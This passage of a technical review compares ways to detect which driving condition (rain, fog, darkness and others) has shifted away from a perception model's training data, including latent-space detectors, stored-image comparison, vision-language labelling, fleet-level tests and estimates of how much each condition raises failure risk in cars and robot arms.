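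A single density, like a likelihood computed from pixels, can't show which condition changed. The features probably contain enough information to tell fog from darkness, so a small classifier trained on them could identify the condition. That classifier would need labels, as in the direct approach, but there would be less to train. Keser and colleagues did not test combining the classifier with the density, but doing so would let a car identify changes in the labeled conditions and still raise an alarm for other changes.

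### Comparison with stored images

A detector can also explain an alarm by showing the stored, familiar image closest to the unfamiliar one. Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022) built such a detector in *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, using CARLA images from Cai and Koutsoukos's braking system. They call the stored images memories.

1. Pick a training image at random, store it as a memory and set aside every image within a chosen distance of it. Repeat until each training image is close to some memory, then try random swaps that reduce the total distance.
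2. Compare each new frame with its nearest memories and estimate how probable it is. The distance is based on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images.
3. Raise an alarm when enough of the last few frames are improbable.
4. Take the nearest memory and colour the pixels where the new frame differs most from it.

The 4,488 training images, all with precipitation of 10% or less, were reduced to 145 memories, or to 36 with a looser distance. With 145 memories, the detector missed 2 of 74 heavy-rain runs, raised no false alarms in 26 familiar runs, and took about 20 milliseconds per frame. It also detected all 27 night runs and all 27 foggy runs.

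The coloured pixels work well for objects. The braking system had been trained only on cars, and the simulated car hit the cyclist in all 27 runs that had one ahead. The detector raised an alarm before every collision, and in the published example it marks the cyclist in red. In another test it marked misleading lines painted on the road.

Rain and darkness change pixels all over the image, so colouring the pixels that differ wouldn't help. When the differences are this scattered, the method raises an alarm without an explanation, so it doesn't name the cause of the shifts that the latent dimensions are meant to identify. A person could still compare the frame with its nearest memory and see that one is darker, but that would take too long for a car that has to choose a controller within a second.

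The SSIM-based distance might itself help identify the changed condition, though the paper doesn't explore this. SSIM multiplies a brightness term by terms for contrast and pattern. If a window's mean brightness rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the brightness term falls to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6/(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.92 (leaving out small constants), and the others stay at 1. If haze halves the contrast at the same mean brightness, the contrast term falls to 2 × 1 × 0.5/(1² + 0.5²), or 0.8, and the brightness term stays at 1. Reading the terms separately could distinguish a brighter image from one with less contrast, but not rain from fog.

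### Memories against a β-VAE

The journal version, *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), compares its method with the β-VAE detector of Sundar and colleagues, with both trained on the same CARLA runs.

| Shift | AUROC, memories | AUROC, β-VAE | Runs missed by the β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
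| Heavy rain | 0.97 | 0.48 | 74 of 74 |
| Fog | 1.00 | 0.29 | 27 of 27 |
| Snow | 1.00 | 0.99 | 27 of 27 |
| Night | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 of 27 |

The memory detector missed no run and raised no false alarm. The β-VAE caught none of the snow images because its threshold was too high, even though it ranked them almost perfectly. It did worse than guessing on fog, so no threshold would have helped there. Fog may have moved the latent code towards the standard normal distribution, which lowers the KL score.

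The comparison may understate how well the β-VAE can perform, because a rival team trained it and VAEs need careful tuning. It also tests detection rather than attribution, and it doesn't include the later tuned β-VAE. Still, the result shows that it is easy to end up with a latent dimension that doesn't respond to heavy rain.

The 2024 detector also handles the similarity of neighbouring video frames better than the martingale does. It combines the p-values of n frames into their harmonic mean:

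p = n/(1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ).

If every frame on a shadowed stretch of road has a p-value of 0.05, the harmonic mean is also 0.05, however many frames there are. The martingale turned 20 such frames into odds of 12 million. According to the paper, comparing the harmonic mean with a suitable cut-off bounds the false-alarm rate even when the p-values depend on one another. But the bound applies to each window, so at 20 frames a second, a rate of 1% would still allow a false alarm about every five seconds on average.

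### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words, so it can name a condition without anyone having to interpret a latent dimension. The prompt lists the allowed answers for each factor, such as "dry, wet or snow" for the road surface. Software then checks that the reply uses only those answers and compares it with the conditions listed for the driving model's training data. If the reply is "night" and all the training images are from daytime, the system reports time of day as the condition that changed.

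The model can identify what is in the picture but not what the driving model has learned, so somebody has to list the familiar conditions. The labels are also coarse. "Heavy rain" doesn't distinguish 50% precipitation from 60%, a difference that was enough to cause a crash in CARLA.

Yang, Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model, on their CARLA frames. The first three rows of the table show results without extra training, and the last row shows results after fine-tuning on labelled frames.

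| Model | Road surface | Weather | Time of day | Artificial lighting | All four right | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 79% | 44% | 99% | 30% | 9% | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 85% | 57% | 99% | 69% | 44% | 0.91 |
| 8 billion | 84% | 57% | 98% | 77% | 43% | 1.30 |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 1.18 |

The weather scores are poor, given that guessing between clear skies, heavy rain and dense fog would be right about a third of the time if the three were equally common. The simulated weather may not resemble the photographs that made up most of the model's training data. Fine-tuning solved the problem for these conditions, but it turned the model into a classifier trained directly on thousands of labelled frames.

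Real images pose a different difficulty because the right answer is often unclear. *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision and several open models on 257 scenes from German roads. The best model for weather was right 76.7% of the time, but its F1, averaged over all weather types so that rare ones count equally, was only 37.5%. In one scene with snow on the ground and raindrops on the lens, most models answered "snowy". In a tunnel, where the correct answer was "undefined", most answered "clear", probably because of sunlight from behind.

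Results were better for questions about the road surface. The best model reached 99.2% accuracy and an F1 of 86.6% on them, compared with 88.7% and 81.6% for glare. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL also did better on the road surface than on the weather. To allow for reduced grip, it makes sense to ask whether the road is wet rather than whether it is raining.

Light rain is probably the hardest case. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL recognised every snowy highway scene and over 90% of the clear ones, but mistook some rainy scenes for clear ones when the visual signs of rain were faint. Models have improved quickly since then, so current ones may do better, but not on images where the rain isn't visible.

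Delay depends heavily on the size of the model and the length of its answer. *LightEMMA* (2025) measured between 4.5 and more than 40 seconds per frame for general-purpose models, but those models reasoned through a whole driving decision. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL produced only labels and took 1.18 seconds, close to the 0.97 seconds that the tuned β-VAE needed to raise an alarm. But VLM-CASE asks for new labels only every two seconds, so a change that occurs just after one image is taken could go unreported for about 3.2 seconds, or 44 metres at 50 km/h. This delay is short enough for most changes in weather, but too long for the entrance to a dark tunnel.

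Unlike the 2021 and 2022 studies, VLM-CASE also uses the labels. The road surface label determines how much grip the controller assumes, and the weather and lighting labels determine how much extra distance it keeps. Yang, Li and colleagues report that the adaptive controller completed all 54 runs of a simulated emergency stop behind another car. The same controller with settings fixed for a dry, clear day completed 81.5% of the runs overall and half of those on snow. Naming the condition can therefore make a simulated car safer, at least when every condition is on the list and the engineers have matched the assumed grip to the simulator.

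### Comparing weeks of road tests

A company that runs many cars may want to know what changed between two weeks of driving, rather than what is odd about one frame. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question using about 177,000 recordings of other vehicles cutting in ahead of a self-driving car. Each recording lasts 10 to 15 seconds and contains positions, speeds and road features, but no camera images.

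1. An encoder compresses each recording to 64 numbers.
2. A classifier tries to tell from those numbers which week a recording came from. If the two weeks are alike, it can do no better than 50%.
3. If its accuracy on new recordings is a, then 2(a − ½) estimates how much of the difference between the two distributions it can detect, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. If the difference is moderate, the method searches the latent space for neighbourhoods where one week is clearly over-represented.
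5. People look at recordings from those neighbourhoods and describe what they have in common.

Between weeks in the same region, the accuracy was 53.3%, which gives a difference of about 0.07. Inspecting the neighbourhoods revealed more U-turns after the test routes changed, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the cars. Between regions, the accuracy was 66.5% and the difference 0.33. This is above the level at which the method stops searching for local causes, because almost every neighbourhood would then differ.

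No one had to list U-turns or roadworks in advance, which is an advantage over classifiers and reserved dimensions. But a person has to name the condition, and the answer comes after weeks of driving. The method also can't find rain unless the encoder receives an input that depends on it. Camera images would be the obvious addition, but Lu and colleagues did not test them.

When Lu and colleagues added a KL penalty to the training, the classifier could still tell the weeks apart, but the search found no differing neighbourhoods. They think that too much regularisation blurs local differences in density. The same penalty gives a β-VAE its compact code, so using one as the encoder may make this kind of inspection harder.

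### Labels, causes and the unexpected

| Approach | Labels it needs | What it can name | Response to a cause nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned β-VAE | Scene labels, to choose the model and find its dimensions | Factors with a responsive dimension | "Some other cause", if the detector's dimensions react |
| Rule-trained VAE | Groups of images that differ in one factor | Factors with a reserved dimension | No alarm, or a listed factor gets the blame |
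| Direct classifier or regressor | A class or value of each factor for the training images | The labelled factors | No alarm, or a listed factor gets the blame, unless a general detector runs beside it |
| Density of pretrained features | No factor labels, but a few unfamiliar images to set the threshold | Nothing | An alarm without a cause |
| Stored example images | None | The part of the image that differs, if it is compact | An alarm, with the nearest familiar image for a person to compare |
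| Vision-language model | None, or thousands of labelled frames for fine-tuning | Conditions listed in the prompt | A wrong label from the list, unless the prompt allows "undefined" or a free answer |
| Two-sample test on fleet data | Only the date or place of each recording | Whatever people recognise in the differing recordings | A differing neighbourhood, if the cause is common enough and affects the recorded data |

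## Whether the changed condition is the one that harms the driving

An alarm that correctly names rain shows that the rain is outside the training range, but not that it makes a failure more likely. The driving model may still drive well in the rain, or the dark city street may be the greater danger. Switching controllers because of the alarm also relies on the rain making a failure more likely, which a latent reasoner doesn't support.

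### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope of f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}.

An ideal safety monitor would reject every input outside this scope, while an ideal OOD detector would reject every input outside the training distribution. The scope changes with the model, but the training distribution is the same for every model trained on the same data.

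Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference by brightening small photographs in three steps. An image classifier got 93.7% of the originals right, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% after the first, second and third steps. A detector that flagged every image from the first step would be correct that the images had changed, but it would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

They also simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when those images showed new kinds of objects, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier had made those errors on familiar images. The detector did worse on changes such as brightness and blur. These experiments used classifiers, but the distinction applies to driving if "correct" means that the drive ends without a failure.

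A latent reasoner's output depends on the camera image and on the images used to train and calibrate the VAE, not on the driving model's steering. Two driving models trained on the same footage would therefore get the same alarm at the same moment, even if one was steering well and the other was about to leave the road.

Some monitors test for harm directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should warn about harmful shifts but not benign ones, and it tests whether a measure of risk has risen significantly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if it raises the model's risk too far above its normal level. These tests can show that performance has fallen, but they can't identify which condition caused the drop.

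### How much each factor lowers driving success

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Amir Mallak and Alaa Maalouf measured how much driving success falls when particular factors change. They describe each environment by five factors:

- scene (rural or urban);
- season;
- weather (dry, rain or snow);
- time (day or night);
- other road users (cars or animals).

They trained most of their driving models on rural roads with cars on dry summer days, then tested them with zero to three factors changed in VISTA, a simulator that builds realistic scenes from recordings of real drives. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the model's steering determined the next camera image, so small errors could build up. Each condition had 100 episodes of 200 steps, each lasting just under seven seconds. An episode succeeded if nothing, such as a collision, ended it early.

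| Change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Summer to fall | 9.6% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Fall to spring | 84.6% |

Moderate rain, the standard example in the work on latent dimensions, harmed the driving least. A system that responded the same way to rain and nightfall would overreact to rain or underreact to nightfall.

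The direction of a change also matters. Going from night to day reduced success more than twice as much as going from day to night, and a KL score can't show which way the condition changed. The comparison is rough because the averages don't all cover the same models. Only models trained at night can have a night-to-day drop.

The choice of training conditions had a large effect too. A model trained on snowy winter days succeeded in 98% of episodes when one factor changed, compared with 65% for the same kind of model trained on dry summer days. Each change was out of distribution for the snow-trained model, but hardly any required a response. When two factors changed, its success rate fell to 49%.

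### Changes that offset or reinforce each other

If an urban scene and night affected success independently, their success rates of 0.69 each would multiply to about 0.48, a drop of 52%. The measured drop for both together was 28.6%, slightly less than for either alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. Other pairs were far more harmful. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together cut success by 81.0%.

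A driving model trained on dry rural roads succeeded in 60.6% of episodes in a dry city and 80.7% in a rainy one. It used features from BLIP-2, a pretrained network that links images and text. A rain alarm in the rainy city would have been correct, but the model would apparently have driven worse without the rain.

With 100 episodes per condition, a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance if the episodes are independent. But VISTA works from recorded drives, so the dry and rainy tests may have used different streets, which could explain the gap. Mallak and Maalouf also acknowledge that their categories are coarse and that the results need checking on real roads.

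These interactions are a problem for a system with a separate response for each factor. Even if an engineer has measured the harm from rain and from darkness separately, the two numbers don't determine the harm from rain at night.

### Why the same rain alarm needs different responses

Driving models also differ widely in how well they cope with the same changes. Mallak and Maalouf compared models that learned to process images from scratch with models that used frozen features from pretrained networks.

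| Source of visual features | Success, one change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 2,355 ms |
| CLIP | 87% | 85% | 89% | about 67 ms |
| DINO | 86% | 82% | 85% | about 40 ms |
| Vision transformer from scratch | 63% | 56% | 49% | 17 ms |
| Convolutional network from scratch | 41% | 41% | 39% | about 7 ms |

BLIP-2 is far too slow for a moving car, but the DINO and CLIP models could keep up with a camera that takes 13 pictures a second. With these two models, many alarms about unfamiliar conditions would need little or no response, whereas a single change was usually enough to make the convolutional network fail.

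*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to redraw real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow and dusk. It kept the road layout fixed, whereas VISTA may change the streets along with the weather. On styles absent from training, the scores of three planners (the models that choose the car's path) fell by 10.1%, 7.9% and 5.8%. When each planner used a frozen DINOv3 network to process the images, the drops were only 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.7%. These figures pool five styles, so they don't isolate the effect of rain.

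In a test with a smaller DINOv3, the score fell by 2.2% with frozen weights and by 7.5% when the team also trained the network on driving. Retraining a driving model can therefore change which alarms matter, even if its design stays the same.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee robust driving. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic, and differ only in one planned change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones. Across the seven models, the relative drop in success ranged from 11.5% to 31.8%. The changes involved objects, layouts and behaviour rather than weather, so a model that is robust to rain may not be robust to them.

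Results from a real car show how a standard response could go wrong. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen driving at 20 km/h on a city street. Using the camera, a steering network similar to DAVE-II still completed the route with the strongest simulated raindrops, but it failed at the three highest levels of sun glare. It also failed with the strongest darkening but not with the strongest brightening, so whether a change in brightness is harmful can depend on its direction.

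A second driving system on the same car used lidar, and it failed at all three levels of simulated rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues had suggested switching from the camera to radar or lidar in heavy rain. In this car, switching to lidar could have meant giving up a camera system that coped with the rain for one that failed. The two rain simulations aren't equivalent, since one draws drops on the camera image and the other removes or weakens laser returns. There also appears to have been only one run per level.

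Lambertenghi and colleagues found that measuring harm on recorded images, though easier, is unreliable. The raindrops caused an average squared steering error of 0.80 on recorded footage, yet the car finished the route. Glass-like blur caused an error of only 0.23, but the car oversteered at the three highest levels. Deciding what a rain alarm should trigger therefore requires closed-loop tests of each driving model, repeated after retraining.

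### From conditions to a collision rate

The response also depends on the rest of the car. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should assess the competence of the whole robot in unfamiliar conditions. An earlier driving project had tried to do this with numbers. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, estimate a collision rate that changes with the weather and with the outputs of the car's monitors. For one type of hazard, the calculation is

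collision rate = hazard rate × chance that the driving network fails to respond × chance that the emergency brake fails.

Suppose the car meets one stopped vehicle a minute, the camera network misses 20% of them, and the brake fails in 10% of those cases. The car then has 0.02 collisions a minute. If rain raises the brake's failure rate to 30%, the collision rate triples to 0.06, even though the network is no worse. Rain had this kind of effect in the CARLA tests because it added noise to the radar that controlled the brake.

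Hartsell and colleagues used a β-VAE monitor's output as one input to a changing estimate of the collision rate, but the monitor couldn't provide the probabilities that safeguards would fail. To estimate these for one safeguard, they ran 300 simulated scenes and recorded whether it worked. In 608 further runs, the changing estimate predicted the number of collisions better than a constant average rate did, although it was too high in the most dangerous conditions.

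The system takes the amount of rain as an input, so a rain reasoner could provide it. But the calculation combines conditions as if they were independent, so it could easily misjudge combinations like those that Mallak and Maalouf found to offset or reinforce each other.

### Estimating the effect of removing one condition

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) directly address the harm a condition causes in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, using a latent code with separate parts for different conditions. A "corruption" is a visual change such as fog or poor light. Their method is for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They have not tested it on driving.

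For a scene s with a set of corruptions c, let r(c; s) be the probability that the robot fails its task. The harm from corruption k is the amount by which the risk would fall without it:

Δₖ = r(c; s) − r(c without k; s).

If the risk is 0.9 with fog and blur but 0.3 with blur alone, Δ for fog is 0.6. Measuring this directly requires repeated attempts from the same starting point, with and without the fog. The method estimates it from a single image and the instruction:

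1. A frozen pretrained network, SigLIP, turns the image and instruction into features.
2. One encoder compresses these features into a scene code of 32 numbers. Another produces a corruption code with a separate block of four numbers for each corruption.
3. A small network predicts the risk of failure from both codes.
4. To estimate the effect of fog, the system sets the fog block to zero, leaves everything else unchanged and predicts the risk again. The difference is the estimate of Δ.

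The system reports any negative difference as zero. It would therefore miss a corruption that helps, as rain seemed to help in the city.

Setting a block to zero is meaningful only if zero stands for "no fog" and the fog isn't also represented elsewhere. The training uses several losses and one fixed step to bring this about:

- **Presence loss.** Each block has to reveal whether its own corruption is in the image.
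- **Anchor loss.** A block has to be close to zero when its corruption is absent.
- **Projection.** Before training the scene encoder, the researchers find the directions in the features from which a linear classifier can recognise corruptions, and remove them.
- **Adversarial loss.** A rival network tries to tell from the scene code whether any corruption is present, and the scene encoder learns to reduce it to guessing.
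- **Failure loss.** The predicted risk has to match whether the robot failed.
- **Consistency loss.** After the fog block is set to zero, the average predicted risk has to match the average for images that have the same other corruptions but no fog.

The presence and adversarial losses play roles similar to those of the adaptation and isolation rules in the rule-trained VAE. The failure and consistency losses, which have no counterpart there, connect the code to harm.

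### How accurate the estimates were

Sobolewski and colleagues tested two robot models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on ten simulated tasks with six corruptions: changed lighting, a different table, a different camera view, an added object, blur and fog. Each model attempted 200 episodes with no corruption and 2,300 with one or more. The corrupted episodes covered each corruption alone, all 15 pairs and two sets of three, with 100 episodes for each condition.

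The table shows the average error in Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The vision-language models received one example of success and one of failure for each corruption, plus an uncorrupted pair, and rated how responsible each corruption was for failure from 0 to 10. The single-network baseline predicted the corruptions and the failure without separate codes.

| Method | OpenVLA, one corruption | OpenVLA, several | π0.5, one corruption | π0.5, several |
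|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Single network | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The method with separate codes recognised the corruptions with over 99% accuracy. The single network and the stronger vision-language models exceeded 90%, but their errors in Δ were much larger, so a system can name a condition correctly and still misjudge its effect. The single network misjudged the effect because it could predict the risk from the image features alone, so changing its corruption outputs had little influence on the prediction.

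Comparing errors gives the trained method an advantage, because it learned from about 1,500 labelled episodes per robot model. A responsibility score is also not quite the same as a reduction in risk, so a fairer test is to compare which corruption each method would remove first. For OpenVLA, removing the corruption chosen by the separate codes missed 0.01 of the possible reduction in risk on average, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for the vision-language models. For π0.5, two of the vision-language models missed only 0.03, so their rankings were nearly as useful.

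Each condition had only about 20 test episodes, so the measured failure rates are uncertain by up to about 0.11 (one standard error). Some of the remaining error may therefore be measurement noise. The measured effects are also averages over whole conditions, so the test can't show whether an estimate is right for a particular scene.

Removing corruptions one at a time can be misleading. When OpenVLA faced changed lighting and a different camera view together, the estimated benefit was 0.04 for correcting the light and 0.19 for correcting the view. The estimate for correcting both was 0.86, close to the measured 0.85. Either corruption was usually enough to cause failure, so fixing only one helped little. A driving system that ranked rain and darkness by their separate effects could wrongly dismiss both.

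### Which parts of the training mattered

The researchers removed one part of the training at a time and measured the effect on OpenVLA with one corruption present. The average error was 0.092 with the complete method, 0.370 without the presence loss, and 0.132 without the consistency loss. Removing the anchor loss barely changed the error but made the method choose worse corrections when several corruptions occurred together.

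The separation of scene and corruption was incomplete and contributed less to accuracy than one would expect from the design. A test network could still detect corruptions from the scene code with a score of 75, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Without the adversarial loss, the score rose to 99.8, but the error in Δ hardly changed. In this experiment, accuracy depended more on each block having a reliable "absent" value, and on the predictions matching cases without the corruption, than on keeping corruption out of the scene code.

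The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. Sobolewski and colleagues retrained the method on hardware episodes. They collected 150 of these, 25 for each of six conditions.

| Corruption | Measured effect | Estimate | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Distracting object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

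The close match is less impressive than it looks. It comes from only one task, and the measured effects include the training episodes, so a model that had learned each condition's average failure rate would also score well. The darkness and the object were physically present, but the researchers added the fog and blur to the camera images.

### What a driving version would need

The method needs a fixed list of corruptions, labels showing which are present, and a record of whether each episode failed. The CARLA studies of 2021 and 2022 had labels for rain, brightness or city, but they didn't link the images to failures of the driving model. A simulator could supply both the labels and the failure records. With the same numbers of episodes as in the robot study, rain and brightness would require a separate set of 500 simulated drives for each driving model: 200 in familiar conditions and 100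 each for rain, brightness and both together.

Collecting such data on real roads would be dangerous because the method learns from failures. Removal also suits driving conditions less well. Fog can be absent, but a road always has some brightness and some type of surroundings, so zero would have to stand for a familiar value, such as daylight or a rural road.

Other driving studies already examine which part of a scene affects the outcome. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes one object at a time from a CARLA scene, runs the drive again and measures how the car's behaviour changes. This measures the effect directly, but only in a simulator and only for objects, not weather. *CorrectAD* (2025) instead prompts a model to classify the cause of a planner's collision as the foreground, the background or the weather. The robot results are a reason to check such classifications against measured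 failures.

A car can't stop the rain the way someone supervising a robot arm can turn on a lamp, so for driving it would be more useful to estimate how much the risk falls if the car slows down, changes controllers or hands over to a person. That requires outcome data for each response as well as each condition, including drives in which the car detected rain but didn't change how it drove.
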